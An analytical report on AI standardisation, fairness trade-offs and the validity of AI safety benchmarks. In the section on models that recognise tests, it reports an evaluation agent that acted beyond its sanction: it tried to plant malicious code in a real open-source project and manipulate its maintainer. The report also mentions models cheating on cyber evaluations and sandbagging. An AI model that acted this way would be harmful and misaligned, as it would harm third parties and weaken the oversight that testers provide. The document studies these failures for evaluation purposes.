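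Researchers could test this view if they had the committees' working papers. They could follow a clause from its first draft to the published text, note who asked for each change, and see whether comments from companies weakened requirements more often than comments from others. They could also check how often a requirement was removed on the stated grounds that no valid test existed. Confidentiality rules prevent such a study. CEN and CENELEC could start by publishing the comments from each enquiry, along with each commenter's employer and, for consultants, the client. This would not require opening the meetings, and EN 18286 alone would provide 1,288 comments to study.

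## The view that acceptable risk is a political choice

According to Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law. Critics who share this doubt say that better tests cannot close part of the gap in standards, because legislatures or courts should decide how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it and which rights take priority when they conflict.

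### Who decides what is acceptable

The AI Act leaves these questions open. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who decides this, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy".

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) use an app that detects skin cancer to show how much the word "appropriate" leaves undecided. A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm means an unnecessary examination and some worry. A developer could give missed cancers more weight, but choosing the weight means deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. As with the X-ray model, the required accuracy also depends on whether the app replaces a specialist's check or only supplements it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to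 prescribe procedures and leave these choices to providers.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, made a constitutional argument about harmonised standards while the Act was still a proposal. A provider can in theory ignore a harmonised standard and interpret the law for itself, but following the standard is cheaper and legally safer, so in practice the standard becomes the real rule. Even a technical safety standard contains a judgement about acceptable risk. Private bodies make that judgement, most of the people it affects have no experience of standardisation, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standard.

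They also saw a legal dilemma. Without court review, nobody checks the value judgements in standards. But if courts review standards as law, they come close to admitting that private bodies have been making law, something EU case law dating from 1958 restricts. The Court of Justice's 2024 ruling that harmonised standards are part of EU law makes this second problem more pressing. Their argument implies that the value-laden parts of a standard should be decided by a body that voters or courts can hold to account.

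Others take a similar view. In its *Guidance for co-legislators* (2024), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises legislators drafting laws that involve personal data to settle essential questions about fundamental rights in the law itself. The digital rights network EDRi argues in *The role of standards and standardisation processes* that harmonised standards must not be used to make decisions that need a democratic process. Smuha et al. (2021) objected in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* that the proposed AI Act gave the public no say in what counts as an acceptable residual risk.

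Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt make a more practical proposal in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024). They want standards to prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people close to each use of a system can make informed ethical decisions. They argue that standards bodies lack the legitimacy to answer hard ethical questions themselves. Writing down only existing consensus, as one major standards body has usually done, would create a false sense of safety and leave the unresolved questions to developers.

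For the CV-screening tool, this would have much the same effect as making providers publish their limits and results. But it leaves open who should decide whether the risk is acceptable. The employer sees the tool in use, but the rejected applicant bears the risk, and an employer in a hurry to fill a post may judge it no better than the provider.

The wording of the law also affects who decides which risks are acceptable. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce residual risk "as far as possible", having regard to the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable if read narrowly and preferred a test of reasonableness. One danger of the original wording, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that a firm that had matched the state of the art could say it had done everything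 possible. The companies and committees that shape the state of the art would then in effect decide when a risk to rights was acceptable. A reasonableness test at least makes the trade-offs visible, though somebody still has to make them.

In 2019, NIST was unsure how ethical considerations should enter standards. It wrote that technical standards could not address every ethical issue and that specialists in law and ethics should consider such questions. But it left the decision about which risks to accept to "system owners and users", within existing regulations and policies. For the CV tool, those are the software firm and the employer, not the applicant.

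### A conflict that research cannot remove

In at least one case, there is a mathematical proof that research cannot make these choices. Two reasonable measures of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together, however good the data are.

The best-known example is COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its results in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the software, used a different measure and replied that the label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

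In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two measures conflict. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision, as in the X-ray example, is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high risk. The four quantities are tied together:

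false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The formula follows from counting people in a group of size *N*:

1. *Np* people reoffend, and the tool catches *Np* × (1 − miss rate) of them.
2. For each correct label there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, so multiplying by that fraction gives the number of false positives.
3. *N*(1 − *p*) people do not reoffend. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false-positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

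Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 40 / 800 = 0.05 |

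A person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a similar person in group B. The developer can equalise the false-positive rates only by making one of the other measures unequal:

| What is equal | Group | Precision | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
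| Miss rate and false-positive rate | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| | B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Precision and false-positive rate | A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

If the tool's miss and false-positive rates are equal for both groups, half of the high-risk labels in group B are wrong. If its precision and false-positive rates are equal instead, it misses 400 of the 500 reoffenders in group A, and their future victims are harmed. No experiment can determine which of these outcomes a court should prefer.

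Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They require scores to be calibrated, so that 30% of the people in each group who are given a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and non-reoffenders the same average score, *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, which is the share of the group who reoffend. So *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*). If the base rates differ, the same *x* and *y* can fit both groups only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the tool never makes a mistake.

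Better research can make the conflict less severe. If the tool's precision rose to 0.95 and its miss rate fell to 0.05, the false-positive rate would be 0.05 for group A and 0.0125 for group B. The difference would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4, but group A's rate would still be four times group B's. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether one compares differences or ratios, which is also what the face recognition researchers disagreed about.

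Research can also question the base rates. Courts and developers usually count arrests, not crimes, so if the police watch group A more closely, some of the gap between 0.5 and 0.2 may not be real. But where base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the choice remains. The proof covers only comparisons between groups, and it doesn't show that politics explains every limit missing from AI standards.

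### Bias and rights in the European drafts

International guidance describes competing measures of bias without choosing between them. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report that CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2023, explains several, including equal false-positive rates and equal selection rates. JTC 21's draft on bias, prEN 18283, has a more ambitious title. The AI Standards Hub lists it as covering "concepts, measures and requirements", but the draft's scope doesn't specify which measure takes priority when two conflict.

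The risk management draft, prEN 18228, treats rights in more legal detail. CEN distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which the law lets others limit under certain conditions. A provider can weigh interference with a qualified right against the system's purpose, but cannot do this for an absolute right. Absolute rights are hard to fit into a method based on the probability of harm, because a provider can rarely show that the probability is zero.

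Annex C, which is only informative, takes up about five of the draft's 71 pages. It covers how the protection of rights varies and how to set criteria for when interference with them is acceptable. The draft also recognises "proxies", such as charities, legal representatives and ombudspersons, who can speak for affected groups. Involving them could give a provider's criteria a better basis, but would not give the provider a court's authority.

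Deciding which risks to fundamental rights are acceptable resembles a court's work. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights, that courts usually decide how serious a violation is and what can justify it, and that their answers vary between countries. The draft quality management standard, in the version on ELOT's *prEN 18286* page, refers readers to the Charter and to prEN 18228 for the scope and strength of these rights. prEN 18228 leaves the provider to set the criteria for acceptable risk.

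If a provider misjudges how much risk is acceptable, there may be no quick remedy. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that the Act gives authorities powers to obtain information and test systems, but creates no tribunal that could halt a system's use on fundamental rights grounds alone.

Pouget and Zuhdi propose that the European Commission set the thresholds with civil society. For example, the Commission could decide that a consistent 20% disparity between protected groups in job-evaluation scores requires investigation, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical services. Under Article 41 of the final Act, the Commission could do this by adopting common specifications if harmonised standards do not adequately address fundamental rights.

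A US precedent is the four-fifths rule for hiring, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A public authority can also choose a lenient threshold. The original CV tool recommended keeping 70% of applicants with a career gap and 82% of those without, a ratio of 85%. It would pass if the rule covered career gaps, although a provider with a limit of 5 extra rejections in 100 would have had to redesign it.

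### China's pass marks

China has gone further than the international and European committees by setting numerical requirements for chatbots. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024, little more than six months after the country's rules on generative AI took effect. Providers must assess their systems against it when they register a public service with the authorities. It became the basis for a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

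The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services. Its main numerical requirements are:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
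| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The refusal tests in the last two rows work as a pair, because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The bank of questions that a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot comply by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. The chatbot in the earlier example, which refused 90% of dangerous requests and about 3% of harmless ones, would fail the first test and pass the second.

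These figures measure how often a model's answers are acceptable on questions that the provider has assembled. Like a confusion matrix, they don't account for the severity of failures. A model can also reach the overall pass mark while failing every question on one risk. For example, the bank needs only 50 questions on incitement to ethnic hatred. If the provider drew its 1,000 questions in proportion, about 25 would concern that risk, and a model that failed them all could still score 97.5%.

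The document also tells providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but sets no pass mark for them. It does not explain why 90% of answers must be acceptable, rather than 85% or 99%.

China's example shows that a committee can set limits quickly, without waiting for measurement science, if a government wants them. The most contested choice is what to count as a risk, and China's list includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Many people outside China would call a high score on that item censorship. A public authority made the choice, but the example is less helpful to European critics because they want a legitimate decision that the people affected can influence and challenge.

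### Why a political limit still needs measurement

Defenders of measurement can accept most of this argument and reply that a political limit still needs something to be measured against. European rules on medical tests combine a political limit with such a reference point. Pouget and Zuhdi describe common specifications in which the Commission set out how many experiments to run when evaluating tests for conditions such as HIV, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, which metrics to record and what thresholds to meet. A public authority chose the thresholds, but they mean the same thing for every manufacturer because a laboratory can independently establish whether a blood sample is infected.

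Providers can test their models against China's 90% threshold with different question banks, so two could both report 93% and nobody could tell from the figures which model was safer. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that reproducible technical checks can provide stable evidence of conformity even when models and data remain uncertain. A committee can develop such checks without claiming authority over people's rights.

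A good political decision also requires measurement first. A legislature could not sensibly choose between the fairness rules in the COMPAS example without knowing the base rates and how many people each rule would harm. Before Chouldechova's work, it might not have known that it had to choose between them.

Even if acceptable risk is a political choice, politicians don't necessarily make it. The EU's legislators wrote "appropriate" and left the details to standards, and JTC 21 has left them to providers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think uniform thresholds cannot work across such varied uses. That is a good reason not to put a single threshold for all of them in the AI Act, but a weaker reason not to set one for a particular use such as hiring.

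Researchers could inform such decisions by running real hiring tools on the same applications and publishing each group's error rates under each fairness rule, along with the number of people affected. Legislators or the Commission could then choose a rule, and a committee could turn it into a test. Nobody can yet make such a comparison for harmful manipulation or loss of control. If a legislature set a limit for either today, it would have to accept whatever test the provider offered.

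## Whether safety tests measure what they claim

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or shared tests, for AI safety. If even a few of these measured safety well and gave the same result every time, a committee could base an outcome standard on them, and the case for waiting until the science improves would be much weaker. People who want limits soon and people who want measurement science first therefore disagree partly about how good the existing tests are.

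### From a score to a claim

The chatbot in the earlier example refused 90 of 100 dangerous requests. A tester who wants to get from that figure to a claim about safety has to take four steps, and can go wrong at any of them:

1. Define the property. "Safe" might mean that the chatbot refuses to help with crimes, or that its advice never injures anyone. A test of one shows little about the other.
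2. Sample the tasks. The 100 requests stand in for every dangerous request that people might make. If they come from a public list, the developer may have trained the model on that list, and the score partly reflects memory.
3. Score the answers. Refusals are easy to count, but refusing to advise someone in a medical emergency is not safe. The scorer is often another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. The model under test may also cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, according to the summary on UK AISI's blog.
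4. Infer from the score to real use. Users hold long conversations, companies connect the model to other software, and the mix of requests differs from the mix on the list.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Yu and colleagues argue that safety tests are particularly weak here because they use a proxy for a proxy. Designers use a set of prompts as a proxy for safety, then use a number such as a refusal rate as a proxy for the model's behaviour on those prompts.

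### What two reviews found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language-model benchmarks of all kinds. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model filtered those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each. Yu and colleagues looked only at safety benchmarks, recording which risks each one covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its scores to the real world.

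Their counts fit the four steps fairly well:

| Step | Bean and colleagues: 445 benchmarks | Yu and colleagues: 210 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Define | 78% define what they measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested | 38% ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard |
| Sample | 17% use random sampling for at least some tasks | 81% test only for known, predefined risks; 89% use a fixed set of data |
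| Score | 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates; 17% distinguish levels of severity |
| Infer | 53% give evidence of validity; fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks | 68% test only single exchanges with the model |

Contested definitions are especially common in benchmarks for alignment, which are meant to measure properties such as "harmlessness". But a test can have the other problems even when its definition is undisputed. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid. Yet models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

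Yu and colleagues do the same for AIR 2024, one of the more careful safety benchmarks. Its risk categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, so a reader can see whose idea of harm it uses. Its designers also checked the language model that scores the answers against human judges, and the two agreed well. But AIR 2024 reports figures such as an 89% refusal rate without a margin of error. It also tests only single exchanges, mostly with prompts that a language model wrote. It is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model refuses what regulators and companies object to, but weaker evidence of what would happen in use.

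Yu and colleagues also criticise the field for neglecting unforeseen risks, which only two of the 210 benchmarks try to discover. That is a fair complaint about research priorities, but a standard needs a fixed test for a named risk, so a committee could use only the 170 benchmarks that cover known risks. The lack of severity scales is a bigger obstacle to standardisation. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

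The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of the papers in Bean and colleagues' sample, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. Both teams mostly assessed how designers built and justified their benchmarks. A badly justified benchmark could still happen to measure safety well, but a committee couldn't tell whether it did.

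### How much 500 questions can show

Few benchmark designers report uncertainty, although the basic calculation is short. Suppose a tester puts 500 dangerous requests to a model and gets 15 harmful answers, a failure rate of 3%. If the requests are a random sample, the standard error is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so the model's true failure rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 4.5%.

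A second model that gives 20 harmful answers has a failure rate of 4%, well inside that interval. Giving both models the same 500 requests helps, but not enough. Even if the second model failed on every request the first failed on, the two would differ on only five requests, and if they were equally likely to fail, all five differences would go the same way by chance one time in 16. With separate samples, a tester would need about 5,300 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3% and 4%.

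Sampling error also affects whether a model passes a test. China's refusal test requires at least 300 questions and has a pass mark of 95%. With 300 questions, a model that would refuse 93% of such questions in the long run would still pass about one time in ten. If its provider could retry with fresh questions after each failure, the model would more likely than not pass within seven attempts. A standard that sets a pass mark therefore also has to fix the number of questions and the number of attempts.

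#### What NIST has added

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

The difference can be large. If the 3% failure rate comes from 15 requests that always produce a harmful answer, running the whole test ten times gives 3% every time, and the failure rate on this benchmark is certain. But the interval for the failure rate on similar requests stays at 1.5% to 4.5%, because the tester has still tried only 500 of them. If instead every request has the same 3% chance of producing a harmful answer, ten runs amount to 5,000 separate trials, and the interval narrows to about 2.5% to 3.5%.

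To separate the two sources of variation, NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a technique that other sciences use widely but AI evaluators rarely do. In its simplest form, with *p* as the chance that a model answers a question correctly, the formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The evaluator estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from all the results. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. It generally gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than a simple average did, but it required more assumptions. It also revealed differences that can't be seen in an average. A group of models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but on one task their results were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly and varied more from question to question.

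Generalised accuracy is usually the relevant quantity for a safety standard, because the aim is to know how a system will handle requests beyond the 500 in a test. But the method generalises only to questions like those in the benchmark, and no statistical model can show that these resemble what people will ask.

NIST has also drafted broader guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. When it asked for comments in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The 2019 plan, however, had counted performance testing among the subjects that were ready, probably because it was written with narrower systems in mind, such as the fracture detector, whose task and correct answers are clear.

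A later NIST draft instead offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests, in place of "one-size-fits-all" ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital's own test will probably suit the hospital better than a public benchmark, and so be more valid. But if every hospital builds its own, their results will be hard to compare, and a standards committee can't set a common limit for them.

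### Getting the same answer twice

Language models can give different answers when a question is repeated or its wording changes slightly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both effects on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The Google team wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and asked 18 models each question six times.

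The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The team then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row. On that measure, the same five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

Under this calculation, a single error lowers the score sharply. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random are all correct is 5/15, or one third, so a family with one wrong answer in 24 scores only a third. The leading models still did better than their single-try scores would suggest. If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each try, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. In practice, errors cluster. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in every run.

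Wording caused many of the failures. In most question families where any of the 12 best models failed, only one variant caused the failures. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little difficulty with the other three. A safety benchmark that includes only one wording of each dangerous question could easily miss the wording that gets a harmful answer.

Scores also depend on how a laboratory sets up the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on the strict measure at low reasoning effort and 68% at the highest. This setting controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model correctly on the same questions and report scores that differ by a factor of almost two.

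*Humanity's First Exam* includes only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so its scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. It is also not a safety test, and models might refuse dangerous requests more or less consistently than they count mugs. Researchers could find out by building families of dangerous requests in the same way.

### Models that recognise the test

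Unlike a bicycle helmet, which absorbs the same shock in a laboratory as on the road, a language model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. If it does, the tester learns only how the model behaves under test. In April 2026, UK AISI called this an important limitation of its own work on whether models would sabotage safety research.

A UK AISI test that went wrong that summer shows how hard the problem is. The institute was evaluating cyber skills with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to passages from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project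 and win over its maintainer. These efforts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

The agent's written reasoning shows that it noticed the evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent concluding that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have decided that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise.

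If so, the model might have behaved better if it had known the people were real. Another passage Willison quotes from the technical paper leaves open how far the model recognised that they were. UK AISI returned to the incident in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a report on why the model pursued the attack and what others can learn about model behaviour and oversight.

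Testers could replay such a scenario and tell the model that the target is a real person, but the result would be hard to interpret. Anyone can write "this person is real" into a test, so a model has some reason to doubt it. Telling a model that a scenario is simulated can also be wrong. Anthropic found four incidents in which evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

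Comparing models is also difficult. If a newer model attacked less often in the same scenario, its values might have improved, or it might have become better at noticing tests. The attack rate alone would not show which had happened, so a model could meet a standard that set a maximum attack rate through either change.

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure this. A standard could require testers to disclose the signs they find, but it could not specify how to correct the score.

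### What government institutes agree on

The measurement network mentioned earlier began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have tested models together as well as discussing methods. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes one exercise in which they tested two openly available models in ten languages. They produced 6,000 translated prompts and ran more than 130,000 prompts about cybersecurity. Joint testing can reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in another language, which a single institute might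 not have the staff to check.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out eight areas on which the network agrees. Evaluators should set clear objectives beforehand, make their work transparent and repeatable, and match the model's settings to the purpose of the test. They should check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately and explain the main findings so that non-specialists can follow. They should also strengthen validity, including by estimating uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

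These principles are sensible, but they contain no minimum sample and no limit on how far two laboratories' results may differ. The harder matters went into a list of open questions. By July, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports, individual members had proposed answers to three of the five:

| Open question in February | Proposal by July |
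|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models, which explain how the thing measured could lead to harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators with limited resources do first? | France: decide which decision the test will inform, then start with light tests |
| What should evaluators disclose? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that could help misuse |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
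| How should they test whole AI systems? | Singapore: use realistic environments, representative data and several scoring methods |

The question about risk models matters most for validity because, without a risk model, an evaluator has no stated reason to think that a better score means less harm.

The network finished its first guidance document in the same month. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, justify their choice of tasks and keep the data they use to adjust a test separate from the data they report. Several items match almost word for word the checklist that Bean and colleagues had published eight months earlier. Research on validity can evidently reach official guidance quickly when it comes in a usable form such as a checklist.

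But the guidance deals mainly with capability (what a model can do). It excludes propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), tests of safeguards, and the interpretation of results. A capability test can still support a safety claim, because a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack is safe in that respect regardless of its propensity. That argument is becoming less useful as models improve. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Safety claims about such models have to rest on propensity and safeguards.

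European requirements have moved ahead of testing methods. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the thing tested rather than a flaw in the test, and external validity if it carries over to real conditions. Companies that sign the code must demonstrate both kinds of validity for tests of propensity, but NAAIMES has not yet agreed on any practices for these tests.

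A committee could still write a useful standard for reporting safety tests now. It could require evaluators to state the property being tested, the source and number of the questions, the model's settings, the number of runs, the margin of error and any sign that the model recognised the test. None of this needs new science, so there is little reason to wait. There is much more reason to wait before setting a pass mark for propensity, because a model could pass by recognising the test and changing its behaviour.

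### The research a pass mark would need

Laboratories need shared reference tasks to check their testing methods. Chemists check an instrument on a sample whose composition they already know. An AI equivalent would be a model with a known, planted flaw that a good test should find. UK AISI has come close to this with a game in which researchers tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A standard could require a testing method to find a set share of planted flaws before anyone relied on it. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a method that met this requirement might still miss natural flaws.

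Reference tasks must also stay secret, or developers will train on them. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data. Its first tasks, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The same arrangement would suit safety tests.

Comparisons between laboratories would show whether a test is repeatable. Several institutes would independently test the same version of a model, each following only the written method, and publish how much their results differed. If the true failure rate were 3% and each laboratory used a separate sample of 500 requests, two laboratories' results would usually differ by no more than about 2 percentage points by chance. A larger gap would suggest that the method does not specify something important, such as reasoning effort or the choice of scorer.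 The network's members already have the staff and experience to run these comparisons, which would cost far less than inventing new tests.

The hardest studies would test whether safety scores predict harm in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes assessing and predicting downstream impacts among its subjects. Researchers would record many models' scores before release, then check whether the models with better scores caused fewer harmful incidents per million conversations afterwards. They would have to allow for differences in who uses each model and for what. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once real-world prevalence is included.

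Such studies would have to start with harms that are common enough to measure, such as dangerously wrong medical advice, since showing that a failure is very rare is a separate problem. They would also need companies to share usage data and report incidents in a common format, like the one SC 42 is drafting. Field tests could provide some evidence sooner. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how NIST's ARIA programme combines model tests and red-teaming with trials in which people use a system in realistic situations. If a model's benchmark score didn't predict how it behaved with a few hundred volunteers, a committee would have little reason to expect the score to predict its behaviour with millions of users.

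## Whether risk can be estimated well enough to set a limit

A committee could use a test score that reliably predicted harm to tell which of two models was safer, but not whether the safer one was safe enough. That requires an estimate of how likely and how severe a serious harm would be. prEN 18228 leaves both the estimate and the limit to the provider. In some older industries, engineers make such estimates routinely, and the standards themselves contain limits.

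### Where the figures in older standards come from

The electronic safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. As Pouget and Zuhdi explain, the level depends on the risk that a failure would pose, and it determines how well the safety function must perform. For a function that works continuously, the limits are:

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Average time between failures |
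|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 11 years |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 114 years |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 1,140 years |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | 11,400 years |

Civil aviation is stricter still. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this limit from observed accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's own systems, so system failures caused about one per ten million. If an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, limiting each to one in a billion keeps the total at one in ten million.

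No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. For the press that stops when a hand is in the way, invented figures might be 200 dangerous failures per billion hours for the sensor, 50 for the controller and 150 for the brake. Any one of these failures disables the protection, so the rates add up to 400 per billion hours, which meets level 2. If the manufacturer installed a second, identical set and checked both every 1,000 hours, independent failures would disable both sets between checks only about 0.16 times per billion hours. But if 5% of failures have a cause that disables both sets at once, such as a power surge, the rate is about 20 per billion hours, which meets level 3 but not level 4.

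The data for such calculations come from counting failures among thousands of identical parts, and from physics. Heat ages electronic parts predictably, so a laboratory can run them hot to produce years of wear in weeks.

Software doesn't wear out, and even the older standards include no failure-rate calculation for it. IEC 61508 lists development and testing techniques that become stricter as the required safety level rises, so its treatment of software is closer to a process standard. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that this works reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can break it into simple components, check each one alone and then check the combination. They compare machine learning systems to the human body rather than an engine. Nobody designed the inner workings by hand, so engineers have to learn how the system behaves mainly by testing it. The software part of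 IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because AI's functions are so hard to verify in detail.

Redundancy also helps less, because two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake on the same input. The share of failures with a common cause is therefore likely to be far above 5%.

### How much testing can prove

If engineers can't calculate a failure rate from the parts, they can try to measure it by running the whole system many times. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* once this chance has fallen to 5%:

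(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

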